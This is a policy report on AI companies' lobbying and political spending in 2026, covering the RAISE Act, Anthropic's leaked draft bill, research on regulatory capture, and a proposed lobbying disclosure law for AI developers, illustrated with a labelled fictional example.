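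### Money in the 2026 midterms

The Federal Election Commission runs a separate disclosure system for election spending. A traditional political action committee (PAC) can give directly to candidates but faces strict limits. Anthropic set one up in April 2026, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) explains that employees can each give it up to $5,000 a year to support candidates of both parties.

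Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited amounts if they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest in AI, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It favours light national rules over differing state laws. Meta created separate super PACs to support state candidates friendly to the industry.

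Anthropic, by contrast, announced a $20 million donation in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards. The donation was about four times the $5.1 million that the Washington Examiner counted for Anthropic's federal lobbying since 2023. The company's LD-2 reports therefore omit most of its political spending.

Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Anthropic's donation shows that this is an exaggeration, although Leading the Future began with at least five times as much.

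The public knows about the $20 million because Anthropic announced it. Public First Action is a nonprofit, and such groups generally do not have to name their donors. When one gives to a super PAC, the commission's records name the nonprofit but may not show where its money came from.

### New York's frontier AI bill

The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, despite lobbying against it by NetChoice and the American Innovators Network. The bill would have required developers of the most advanced models to adopt safety protocols and banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) reported that by November, industry groups were pressing Governor Kathy Hochul to reject it.

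That month Leading the Future also named the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, as its first target, because he was running for Congress. To follow the campaign, an outsider would need at least the state filings, which covered the attempt to persuade Hochul, and the federal election filings, which covered the spending against Bores. NetChoice's lobbying would appear under its own name, not its members' names.

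Hochul signed the bill in December on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendments removed the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. They also brought many of the definitions closer to those in California's SB 53. But the law kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents, compared with 15 days in California, and the amendments added a state oversight office.

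The industry groups did not get the veto they wanted, but the changes mostly favored them. Lobbying is one plausible reason. Hochul may also have wanted New York's rules to match California's, and President Trump had just ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. The public record doesn't show how much each of these mattered, because it doesn't include what each company asked her office to change. Comparing those requests with her edits would give much better evidence of the companies' influence than their lobbying spending does.

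The New York result fits a wider pattern. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills up to June 2026, finds that the strictest ones failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. The industry may have blocked the stricter bills, or legislators may have preferred rules they knew companies could follow.

### Anthropic's leaked draft bill

The clearest view of a developer's requests in 2026 came from a leak. On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, summarises the main terms:

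- The Commerce Department could stop a model only by persuading a federal court that the risk was foreseeable and imminent.
- The harm would have to exceed SB 53's thresholds ($1 billion in damage, or 50 people killed or seriously injured) and arise in similar ways.
- Independent evaluators would check developers' models and report imminent risks within 72 hours. The developers could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.
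- Federal law would override some state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety or civil rights.

Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. Both bills would require outside evaluation. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that Anthropic's version would let evaluators certify themselves and would never allow the Commerce Department to set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects self-certified evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding checks.

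The court procedure drew even stronger criticism. The judge would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the judge to weigh the harm from leaving the model available. He thought the procedure would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law.

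Hashim concedes that the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in some respects, including security and the risks of automating AI research. Cimino also defended the draft in a statement, which Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces and disputes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said policymakers had wanted to know how Anthropic's published proposals would look as a bill. He argued that the power to halt a model needs safeguards against abuse, and that the risk thresholds came directly from California law. Mowshowitz replied that mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue in court later.

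Within four days of the text becoming public, Cimino admitted that the wording on state laws was not precise enough and promised to revise it. Critics could not have won that concession using the company's LD-2 report, which showed only that the company was lobbying on AI legislation. Any lobbying on the draft in October would first appear in the report due in January 2027, and that report would not include the text.

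In December Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that some congressional offices had requested the language, that he had not read it and that his team had gone further than intended, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. If the offices asked for it in enough detail, the company could try to use the LDA's exemption for written answers. His account also suggests that a company's lobbying position may not exactly match its chief executive's beliefs.

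### What the companies want from government

Anthropic publicly favours mandatory testing, incident reporting and outside evaluation for the most advanced models. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that in May 2025 the company lobbied members of Congress to vote against a bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI. But its own 2026 draft would have overridden some state laws. Cimino says the company has accepted overriding state laws since 2024, but only in exchange for a very strong federal standard. The two positions are consistent in principle, so the dispute is over whether the draft was strong enough.

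OpenAI has put more emphasis on voluntary cooperation with the federal government. The Revolving Door Project, which monitors corporate influence, reports that OpenAI backed and helped with an executive order that Trump signed in June 2026. Under the order, companies can choose to give the government up to 30 days to check a model for cybersecurity risks before release. OpenAI has also asked for national rules to replace conflicting state ones.

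Meta has generally opposed strict rules for developers. In July 2025 it refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic signed. Google has asked for national rules that would override state ones.

Nvidia's main concern is its freedom to sell chips abroad, and some of its largest customers have opposed it on this issue. In November 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft had supported the GAIN AI Act publicly and that Amazon had supported it in private talks with Senate staff. The act would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones for advanced chips, which would have directly benefited cloud companies. Nvidia said the act would restrict competition.

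These disagreements mean one company's lobbying sometimes counteracts another's. This offers drafters of compute rules only limited reassurance, because Microsoft, Amazon and Google can disagree about exports or state laws and still share an interest in stopping a bill that would separate their clouds from their AI businesses.

### What research has found about influence

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry might capture regulation and what that could do to policy. The experts worried most about weak or missing rules, and about rules that favoured some goals too heavily. Experts in 15 of the 17 interviews mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems the government takes up. Advocacy such as lobbying came up in 13, influence over academic research in 10 and control of information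 in nine.

The study helps identify where to look for companies' influence on policy. An LD-2 lobbying report covers part of their advocacy but almost nothing about how they fund research or decide what officials hear about. However, the researchers interviewed 17 experts, whom they did not choose at random, and the interviews show what those experts believed, not how often companies succeeded.

A newer study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), measured one kind of participation directly by collecting public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information from 10 agencies. These comments are among the best records of what companies want, because they usually give a company's position and argument, and sometimes its proposed wording. The researchers began with 13,698 comments and kept 2,664 after removing short submissions, mass campaigns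 and unsuitable files.

They then used AI models to extract each comment's citations and classify the sources, and checked samples by hand. Businesses provided less evidence than other groups in comments of the same length. Universities, government bodies and civil society organisations cited significantly more research and legal sources. A small cluster of organisations accounted for over half of all self-citations.

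One theory of capture is that companies overwhelm regulators with technical information that nobody else can match. Tran and colleagues found little evidence that companies do this through public comments alone. But they counted citations, and a company may influence an agency more with its own unpublished data or in a private meeting. They also removed the shortest submissions, which excluded most comments from individuals, so the study provides little evidence about ordinary members of the public.

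Tran and colleagues review earlier research with mixed findings on whether comments influence rules. Work by Susan Yackee and others found that agencies respond to comments and that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. Love's more recent analysis of 854 federal rules found that in about two thirds of cases, agencies cited comments without changing the binding text. Agencies seem to cite many comments mainly to protect their rules from lawsuits.

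Spending and meetings show that a company tried to influence the rules, but they are only weak evidence that it succeeded. A company may spend most when it is losing. To show that lobbying changed a rule, a researcher needs to know what the company wanted, what the draft contained beforehand, how the text changed and whether anyone else was asking for the same change. Even matching text can mislead. If Congress adopted Anthropic's threshold of $1 billion or 50 people, the wording might come from the company's draft, but it was in California law first.

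Newsquawk relayed a Punchbowl report, citing unnamed sources, that Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar had been close to proposing a bill on advanced AI before disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. If the report is true, one company had considerable influence over the bill, but unnamed sources in a negotiation often have a reason to blame someone else for a delay.

Capture is even harder to prove, because a researcher must show that the rule harmed the public and, as the political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues, that the industry caused that harm. Developers know more than anyone else about how their models behave, so a regulator that refused to listen to them would write worse rules.

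Anthropic's expertise is a good reason to ask it how long a security test takes or how a model might escape its controls, but a poor reason to let evaluators certify themselves, since that would reduce outside checks on Anthropic and every competitor. If an independent laboratory can verify the company's technical claim, officials can use it without relying on the company's word. If nobody outside the company can check the claim, officials can learn from a lobbying record who made it but cannot tell whether it is true.

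## Drafting a lobbying disclosure duty for AI developers

No American law makes AI developers disclose more about their lobbying than other companies do, and no bill in Congress seems to propose this. Anyone who wants such a duty has to draft it, mostly from clauses that lawmakers wrote for other industries or in other countries.

### What lawmakers and campaigners have proposed

Members of Congress had introduced at least 99 bills on AI by October 2026, according to a count that POGO cites. The best-known disclosure bills are about models. In September, two Democratic and two Republican senators introduced the AI Systems Transparency Act (named in a press release on Targeted News Service). *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission would enforce the bill against certain AI companies. *Sen. Britt backs bipartisan AI transparency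 legislation* (Walter, 2026) reports that these companies would have to disclose information about user data, safeguards and risks. On that description, a company could comply without disclosing any meetings with senators.

Three other federal proposals from 2026 also seem to leave lobbying out:

- The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act would make developers summarise their training data, explain how they train their models and state whether they collect user data, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026).
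- The FRONTIER Act would have developers publish safety frameworks and file reports before they release models, according to a supporter's statement on Capitol Releases. An earlier draft also made companies report when AI was a "substantial factor" in mass layoffs, as Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* noted.
- The AUDIT AI Act would direct the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to make public companies explain how they finance AI infrastructure, including through leases and guarantees, according to IANS's *US senators seek greater disclosure of AI financing risks* (2026).

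Campaigners have not filled the gap. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding safety standards, mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to go further. They did not ask for lobbying disclosure, even though the signatories included Common Cause, Issue One and Public Citizen, which all campaign against the influence of money in politics. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) calls for rules that make it easier to "follow the money", but mainly in elections. QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future* campaign, which has more than 50 allied organisations, asks politicians to refuse money from the Leading the Future super PAC, not just disclose it.

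*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) sets out 15 goals for producing better evidence about AI risks. These include reports on where developers get their computing power, but not on their lobbying. Wei and colleagues interviewed experts about regulatory capture and recommended, in general terms, stronger transparency and ethics requirements.

Shareholders in Amazon, Alphabet and Meta have repeatedly proposed fuller reports on the companies' lobbying, including payments to trade groups, though not specifically about AI. One such proposal at Amazon won nearly half the votes in 2022. These votes are usually advisory, and the founders of Alphabet and Meta control most of the votes at their companies.

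### Who files

A disclosure duty that borrowed SB 53's definition of a large frontier developer would cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, but leave out Oracle and Nvidia unless they trained large enough models. It would also leave out investors and trade groups, although cainhillier finds that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and several industry groups lobby consistently on export controls, copyright and safety. Public Citizen reports that software and services companies, a much wider category than frontier developers, accounted for only 30% of AI lobbyists in 2025.

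A rule that covered only developers would also leave out their opponents. OpenAI would have to publish its requests to Congress, while Encode and the groups that signed the September letter could keep theirs private. Companies could fairly complain, and the public would get a one-sided picture of who shaped a bill.

A better option is to define filers by what they lobby on. Anyone who already has to register under the Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA) and spends more than a set amount on AI lobbying in a quarter would file an extra report. The statute would need to list the subjects that count, such as the training and sale of models, AI chips, access to compute and the regulation of large data centres. It would also have to require every filer to name its subjects. Otherwise a group could leave that line blank, as Open Philanthropy Action Fund did, and avoid the duty.

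A threshold of $50,000 a quarter would spare the smallest participants. Cohere, a Canadian developer, budgeted $120,000 for lobbying in 2024, according to *AI Lobby Expands*. That averages $30,000 a quarter, so Cohere would have been exempt. The statute should combine the spending of affiliated organisations so that a large company cannot avoid disclosure by splitting its lobbying among subsidiaries.

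### Which contacts count

A drafter could lower the LDA's 20% threshold so that it covered more chief executives, but companies would still have to estimate how employees spend their time. It would be simpler to count every arranged conversation about AI policy between anyone the company pays and any official, including career civil servants. Similarly, registered lobbyists in Canada report each arranged conversation with a senior official by the 15th of the next month, giving the date, the official's name and the subject.

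The definition of lobbying should include briefings. ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* described lobbyists using slides and briefing papers to explain the technology to lawmakers and their staff, who relied on this help because universities and nonprofits were struggling to keep up. A briefing on how models work, if given while a committee is writing a bill on model testing, may influence the text more than a formal request would. A company could still argue that the briefing was not an attempt to change a law.

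The disclosure duty should exempt some contacts, including testimony and public comments. A developer that warns the government about a dangerous flaw or a cyberattack should not have to disclose the warning within weeks, since that could help attackers or discourage the company from reporting the problem. This exemption should cover only the safety information, so that a company cannot use it to hide a policy request made in the same conversation.

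### Positions and draft text

The form could ask a company whether it supports or opposes each bill, what changes it wants or what wording it has supplied. Massachusetts and Colorado already require lobbyists to state their position on each bill. Ireland goes further by asking lobbyists what results they intended.

The form should ask which provisions of a bill the company wants to change, and how, because a position on the whole bill reveals little. Anthropic could truthfully report that it supports federal safety legislation, but that would not reveal the part of its draft that critics object to, which would let evaluators certify themselves. A company that gives an official proposed wording should attach it to the form, even if the official asked for it. Amodei said congressional offices had requested the language in Anthropic's draft, so a rule that exempted requested text might have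 missed the best-known example of 2026.

Companies might respond by making their suggestions orally. They would still have to report what they suggested, though an oral suggestion is harder to check than a document.

AI companies object to this clause mainly because it would expose their strategy to rivals. If a developer reports that it wants a longer deadline for security tests, a competitor may guess that the developer's next model is behind schedule. The statute should let companies black out technical details, customer names and release dates, as businesses already can when a government agency discloses records under freedom-of-information law. It should still require them to disclose the legal change they want, because the disclosure is meant partly to help rivals learn of the request early enough to oppose it.

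Legislators and companies may also bargain less openly if every tentative draft becomes public the next day. Delaying publication until the end of the month would give them some privacy, but the delay should end sooner if a committee schedules a vote on the text.

### Trade groups

A company can have its trade group make an unpopular request on its behalf. The LDA addresses this by requiring the filer to name any organisation that contributes more than $5,000 towards its lobbying in a quarter and actively takes part in planning or directing it. A broader rule that made the group publish its full membership would also expose members that pay only for training courses or conferences.

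The new duty could keep that rule and also require each company to report its own payments to trade groups. Federal tax law already pushes trade groups to tell members what share of their dues pays for lobbying, because members cannot deduct that share. If a developer pays $120,000 a year and the group uses 40% of its dues for lobbying, the developer would report $12,000 a quarter. The company should also state on the form whether it disagreed with the group on any AI bill it has reported on. Otherwise a reader could wrongly assume that every member of NetChoice opposed New York's RAISE Act.

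### Funded research

Policy research can affect legislation even if its author never meets an official. Casper and colleagues give the example of *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by 17 researchers. Five of them, including a vice president of AI research at Meta and co-founders of several AI companies, had business ties that the article did not mention. A notice added after publication mentioned that several authors had other affiliations, without naming them. The article called for strong evidence before governments adopt highly committal policies. That may be sound advice, but readers could have judged it better if they had known who might benefit.

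The closest precedent is a 2010 law that makes drug and medical device companies report their payments to doctors and teaching hospitals, including research funding. The government publishes these payments in a searchable database. An equally broad rule for AI would cover thousands of ordinary grants for chip design or mathematics. A more useful rule would cover payments for research on AI law or policy, plus any other research that an AI company funds and sends to officials.

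The clause must count free computing time as well as money. A rule limited to cash would not have covered the credits that OpenAI gave METR. A company can value the credits at the price it charges other customers.

### Election spending and advertising

Industry figures and companies had given over $180 million to AI-related super PACs and nonprofits ahead of the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center. Some of this was personal money from executives and investors. A disclosure duty on companies would not cover that money, and probably should not, since election records already list donors to super PACs.

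The records show less about how groups spend the money. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) describes a complaint by Campaign Legal Center alleging that two super PACs sent more than 90% of their spending, over $10 million in all, to two Delaware corporations. Both corporations were registered on the same day and listed mail centres as their addresses. If the allegation is correct, the public could not see who made the advertisements. This is a problem for election law to solve, because the developers that fund a super PAC may not know all of its contractors either.

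A lobbying statute can cover payments to nonprofits. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* describes a 2025 industry campaign that combined super PACs with associated nonprofits and advertising worth millions of dollars. The statute could require a company to report any payment above $10,000 to a group that spends money on elections or on advertisements about AI laws. This requirement would have made Anthropic's $20 million donation to Public First Action public even if Anthropic had not disclosed it voluntarily. Because the company would report its own payment, the nonprofit would not have to name its other donors.

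Utility regulation offers a precedent. Federal accounting rules require electricity companies to record spending to influence elections, legislation, public opinion or officials' decisions in a separate account, 426.4. If frontier compute became a regulated utility, its owners might have to keep such an account even without a disclosure duty, so that customers did not pay for the lobbying.

### Former officials, deadlines and format

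Each new report should list the government posts the developer's lobbyists have held in the past 20 years, the period the LDA uses, even if an earlier report already listed them. It should also include former officials who advise on strategy without meeting anyone in government. This adds little work because the form needs only each post and its dates.

Quarterly reports can arrive after the decision they concern. A meeting on 2 January need not be reported until 20 April, over 100 days later. Daily reporting would be more timely but would produce many mistakes and trivial entries. A fair compromise would be to report contacts, positions and text monthly and payments quarterly. Colorado requires faster updates while its legislature is in session, and a federal rule could require an update within three days when a committee has scheduled a vote.

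The form should use standard codes for bills, offices, companies and people, so that a search for one bill finds every filing on it. Filers would still need free text to describe the change they requested. Anthropic's proposal for safety frameworks would require a company to name a responsible corporate officer, publish the framework on its website and keep old versions for at least five years. Congress could apply the same three requirements to lobbying reports.

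### Lobbying text written by AI

AI systems can now do much of a lobbyist's desk work. *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* (Nay, 2023) tested whether OpenAI's text-davinci-003 could tell if a bill was relevant to a company from a summary of the bill and the company's description of its business. The model was right in 75.1% of 485 cases, only slightly better than the 70.9% it would have scored by always answering "no". A model from earlier in 2022 scored 52.2%. Today's models would presumably do far better.

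Nay had the model write on behalf of Alkermes, a pharmaceutical company, to the sponsor of a bill that would have let the government negotiate the prices the company receives for its drugs. The first letter mostly praised the bill. Nay then told the model to seek changes that would raise the company's profits while giving "broader reasons" for them. The second letter still praised the bill but asked the government to consider research, manufacturing and marketing costs when negotiating prices. An official who received it would not have known that the model had been told to seek higher profits and give other reasons.

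Nay asks how lobbying disclosure law should change in response. The LDA needs attention first because its definition of a lobbyist depends on hours. Suppose an employee spends 125 of her 500 working hours in a quarter on lobbying, mostly preparing papers. She counts as a lobbyist because that is 25% of her time. If an AI system halves the time she needs for this work, the share drops to 12.5% and she no longer counts, even if she meets the same officials and makes the same requests. Counting contacts instead of hours would solve this.

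The statute should also treat any message sent on a company's behalf as the company's own, whether a person or an AI agent sent it. Requiring a label on every AI-assisted letter would add little, since almost every letter would soon carry one. Making companies publish their instructions to the model would reveal more about their motives, but it would also expose confidential advice, and a company could avoid the rule by giving those instructions to a person instead.

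The disclosure form should have a separate line for large campaigns that imitate public opinion. Such campaigns predate AI. In 1935 Senate investigators found that utility companies had paid for thousands of telegrams against a bill to regulate them, many in the names of people who had not agreed to send them. In 2021 New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a federal internet rule were fake, and that a campaign funded by broadband companies had produced 8.5 million of them. AI makes it easy to word each message differently, so officials can no longer identify these campaigns by looking for identical letters. A company should report how many messages it paid for or generated, and how it obtained the senders' consent.

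### A sample entry

Merrow Labs, the fictional developer from the threshold examples, becomes a large frontier developer in 2028. That January, Congress is considering a bill, also fictional, that would require a yearly outside audit of any developer whose main model took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Merrow's extra report for the first quarter might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
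| Provision | Section 6, yearly audits |
| Change requested | Raise the threshold to 10²⁷ operations; no position on the rest of the bill |
| Text supplied | One sentence, attached; committee staff asked for it on 8 February |
| Contacts | Chief executive with two Senate committee aides, 3 February; head of policy with a career scientist at NIST, 1 March |
| Lobbying costs | $200,000, including $60,000 to an outside firm and $12,000 through trade group dues |
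| Funded research | $150,000 and 40,000 chip-hours, worth about $56,000, for a university study of audit costs |
| Elections and advertising | $25,000 to a nonprofit running advertisements about the bill |
| Former officials | Head of policy, counsel to the same Senate committee until 2026 |
| Use of AI | Merrow's model drafted a letter, which the head of policy approved; no mass messages |

A current LD-2 report would show the $200,000, the bill's number and the Senate. It would not show the research or advertising money, which brings the total to about $431,000. It would probably also leave out the chief executive and the scientist.

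The entry also lets a reader work out what Merrow would gain. Merrow's main model takes 2.8 × 10²⁶ operations to train in 2028, so the bill would require an audit. If that figure keeps doubling each year, it would reach 5.6 × 10²⁶ in 2029 and 1.1 × 10²⁷ in 2030, so the change would spare Merrow two audits. The higher threshold might still be good policy because Merrow is so far behind the leaders. But a senator could now ask which other companies the change would exempt, and whether the university study was independent.

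### What compliance would cost

Most of the information is already in Merrow's calendars, invoices and email. The hours below are illustrative.

| Clause | Extra work | Hours per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Who files | Compare AI lobbying costs with the threshold | 1 |
| Contacts | Collect meetings from calendars and check them | 12 |
| Positions and text | Describe each request and attach documents | 8 |
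| Trade groups | Copy the lobbying share from dues notices | 1 |
| Funded research | Identify policy grants and value computing credits | 8 |
| Elections and advertising | List payments to nonprofits | 3 |
| Former officials | Update the list | 1 |
| Frequency | Prepare separate monthly reports | 4 |
| Format | Enter codes, check redactions and get an officer's signature | 12 |
| Total | | 50 |

At $120 an hour, the work would cost $6,000 a quarter, or $24,000 a year. That is 3% of Merrow's yearly lobbying budget if it spends $200,000 every quarter. It would have been 20% of Cohere's $120,000, which is a good reason for the exemption. Amazon has many more meetings to record, but also more staff to record them.

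Casper and colleagues answer a similar complaint about their own 15 goals by arguing that documentation is usually far less of a burden on developers than limits on what they may build. They also argue that if reporting does lead to heavier regulation, as some fear, it will be because decision-makers acted on the evidence. The first argument applies well to lobbying reports, but the second is weaker here because an official could use the records to punish a critic. The statute should forbid agencies from considering a group's lobbying positions when they award contracts, grants or computing time.

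### Records kept by officials

A legislative footprint would put the duty on officials instead. It would cover suggestions from a professor, a foreign company or a small nonprofit that never had to register as a lobbyist. It would also show which suggestions reached the bill, while Merrow's report can list only its own requests.

The United States already has a limited example in a 1993 executive order. It requires the White House office that reviews major regulations to disclose its meetings with outsiders about them, and it requires agencies to identify changes they made at the office's suggestion. These records cover only the last stage of rule-making and do not apply to bills in Congress.

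A legislative footprint may be incomplete because an aide may forget that a phrase came from a company's briefing paper. A footprint attached to a finished bill also omits lobbying that stopped another bill, which may be the most valuable kind for an industry that wants fewer rules. Company reports would cover that lobbying. Because the Constitution protects members of Congress from lawsuits over their legislative work, each chamber would have to adopt the footprint duty in its own rules and discipline members who ignored it.

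The two records work best together. If Merrow reports sending a sentence on 8 February and the committee lists Merrow as the source of that sentence, a reader can trace it from the company to the bill. If Congress will accept only one record, the company report is more practical, because Congress can require it by ordinary law. A state legislature that already publishes committee analyses could add a footprint with little extra work by naming the source of each major amendment.

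### One industry or all of them

Congress has imposed lobbying disclosure on particular industries before, which helps answer the objection companies will raise that a special rule for AI is unfair. It required disclosure from lobbyists for electricity and gas holding companies in 1935 and for subsidised shipping companies in 1936, ten years before it passed its first general lobbying law. Under the 1935 rule, company representatives had to file statements with the SEC about the subject of their lobbying and their pay before they lobbied Congress or certain regulators. The same act also brought the holding companies under federal regulation, so it is an unusually close precedent for combining compute rules with lobbying disclosure.

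Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues more broadly against laws for particular technologies. He thinks public excitement about an invention tends to give way to fear and then to hasty legislation, which goes out of date and protects established companies. He prefers general legal principles that apply to everyone, and warns that large technology companies are likely to shape the rules meant to restrain them. Courts can use old principles to decide whether a chatbot has defamed someone, but only a statute or a rule of Congress can make a company reveal its meetings with Congress. Dickinson's argument is therefore a better reason to reform lobbying law for everyone than to leave it alone.

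General reform has practical advantages too. Amazon would not have to decide whether a meeting about electricity prices was really about AI. Banks and hospitals would report what they wanted from AI laws, and oil companies would report what they wanted from energy laws. But every industry that dislikes disclosure would have a reason to oppose the bill, and thousands of organisations would bear its cost.

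A reasonable compromise is to start with everyone who lobbies on AI above the threshold, then extend the form to other subjects after a few years if it works. Alternatively, Congress could write the general law at once but require detailed reporting of positions and text only from organisations that spend more than $1 million a quarter. That would cover Anthropic, Nvidia and the largest companies in other industries, but few advocacy groups. This second option is easier to defend in court but gives a less complete picture of AI policy than the first.

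### Constitutional limits

The First Amendment protects lobbying as speech and as a way of petitioning the government. Courts have still upheld many disclosure laws, and four decisions indicate how much a new law could require.

In *United States v. Harriss* (1954), the Supreme Court upheld the 1946 lobbying law, reasoning that Congress had not banned lobbying but only wanted to know "who is being hired, who is putting up the money, and how much". To save the law, the Court read it as covering only paid efforts to influence legislation through direct communication with members of Congress. It counted artificially stimulated letter campaigns as direct communication, which helps justify the proposed rule on mass messages. General advertising and research are further from what the Court approved. Lower courts have sometimes allowed broader rules. In 1996, for example, a federal appeals court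 upheld Florida's disclosure rules for indirect lobbying.

In *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010), a nonprofit corporation wanted to distribute and advertise a film critical of Hillary Clinton. The Supreme Court struck down the ban on corporations spending their own money independently to support or oppose candidates. By eight votes to one, it upheld rules requiring sponsors of election advertisements to identify themselves and disclose certain funding. Campaign Legal Center wants to overturn the legal framework that permits unlimited spending, but a drafter can rely on the disclosure ruling. The Court required a "substantial relation" between the disclosure and a sufficiently important public interest, and cited *Harriss* to show that governments may require disclosure of activities they cannot ban.

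*Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) is the main warning for drafters. California required charities to give its attorney general the names and addresses of their largest donors, which it said it needed to investigate fraud and promised to keep confidential. The Supreme Court struck the rule down by six votes to three, holding that a disclosure rule must be narrowly tailored to its purpose, though it need not be the least restrictive option. About 60,000 charities renewed their registrations each year, but the state hardly ever used the donor lists to begin an investigation, and it had accidentally posted many of them online.

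*National Association of Manufacturers v. Taylor* (2009) directly supports the trade group clause. The association, which had about 11,000 members, challenged the LDA's rule on naming organisations that fund and help direct a group's lobbying, arguing that members might face boycotts or harassment. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the rule under the strictest standard of review because it covered only organisations that took an active part in the lobbying. The decision came before *Bonta* and does not bind courts elsewhere, but a rule this narrow should fit *Bonta* fairly well.

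| Clause | Closest decision | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contacts, costs and requested changes | *Harriss* | Low |
| Companies that direct a trade group's lobbying | *Taylor* | Low |
| A company's own payments for election activity | *Citizens United* | Low to moderate |
| Payments for advertisements about laws | *Harriss* and *Citizens United* | Moderate |
| Policy research that the company never sends to officials | None of the four | Moderate to high |
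| All members or donors of an advocacy group | *Bonta* | High |

The form should require companies to report what they requested, not why they hold their views. In 2024 another federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech, finding that it probably forced them to speak on controversial subjects. A rule that made Merrow explain its views on the proper limits of AI regulation would be much easier to challenge than one that made it report having asked for a higher threshold.

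A disclosure rule could be challenged under the First Amendment for singling out certain speakers if it covers only AI developers, or a topic if it covers everyone who lobbies on AI. Since *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), the Supreme Court has been suspicious of laws that treat speech differently according to its topic. Disclosure rules usually face a milder test, and Congress could defend this one with evidence such as vague filings, undisclosed research ties and the money at stake. A law covering every industry would still be the safest option, because it would single out neither AI developers nor AI as a topic.

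Even a lawful disclosure rule can frighten people out of politics. The classic case is *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), in which the Supreme Court protected the civil rights group's membership list because members whose names had been revealed had lost jobs and faced violence. An AI worker who helps a safety group lobby against her employer's position has less to fear, but she could still lose her career. The duty should therefore cover organisations and the people they pay to lobby or advise on strategy, but not volunteers or small donors. Any group should also be able to apply to withhold a name if it shows a reasonable probability of threats, harassment or reprisals.

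A drafter should put the clauses on research and advertising in separate sections and state that the rest of the law survives if a court strikes either one down. Otherwise a dispute over a university grant could suspend the reporting of meetings, requests and draft text, which courts are much more likely to uphold.

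## Enforcing disclosure and checking whether it works

The sample entry for Merrow Labs assumed that the company filled in the form honestly. American lobbying law offers few ways to check this, and prosecutors rarely seek the penalties it provides.

### How officials police American filings

The Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House receive lobbying reports and look for missing ones. They send a written notice to any lobbyist who fails to file. If they get no adequate response within 60 days, they refer the case to federal prosecutors at the US Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia. The prosecutors contact the lobbyist by email, letter and phone, and if they hear nothing for another 60 days, they decide whether to go to court. A civil case can bring a penalty of up to $200,000 per violation, and a criminal conviction up to five years in prison.

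The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, also checks a random sample of filings every year. For its *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), GAO examined 101 of the 71,497 quarterly reports covering July 2024 to June 2025 and asked the lobbyists for supporting documents. It also compared 160 half-yearly reports on political contributions with federal election records.

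| Item | GAO's estimate |
|---|---|
| Income or expenses | Lobbyists had documents for 94% of reports |
| Subject codes | Documents for every code in 87% |
| Federal agencies lobbied | Documents for every agency in 81% of the reports that involved one |
| Names of lobbyists | Documents for every lobbyist in 80% |
| Past government posts | About 22% may have left one out |
| Political contributions | 7% omitted at least one |

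The figure for government posts has a margin of error of nine percentage points and is close to the 21% in GAO's *2024 Lobbying Disclosure* (2025). A missing document does not prove that a report is false, because the law does not require lobbyists to keep records. Congressional guidance only recommends keeping them for six years.

The audit has large gaps. GAO does not look for companies that should have registered but did not, or check whether a report covers all of a company's lobbying. It confirms the general subject codes but does not assess the descriptions of specific issues. The sample included the AI software company C3.AI and the chipmaker Intel, but 101 reports spread across every industry cannot show whether AI companies comply better or worse than others.

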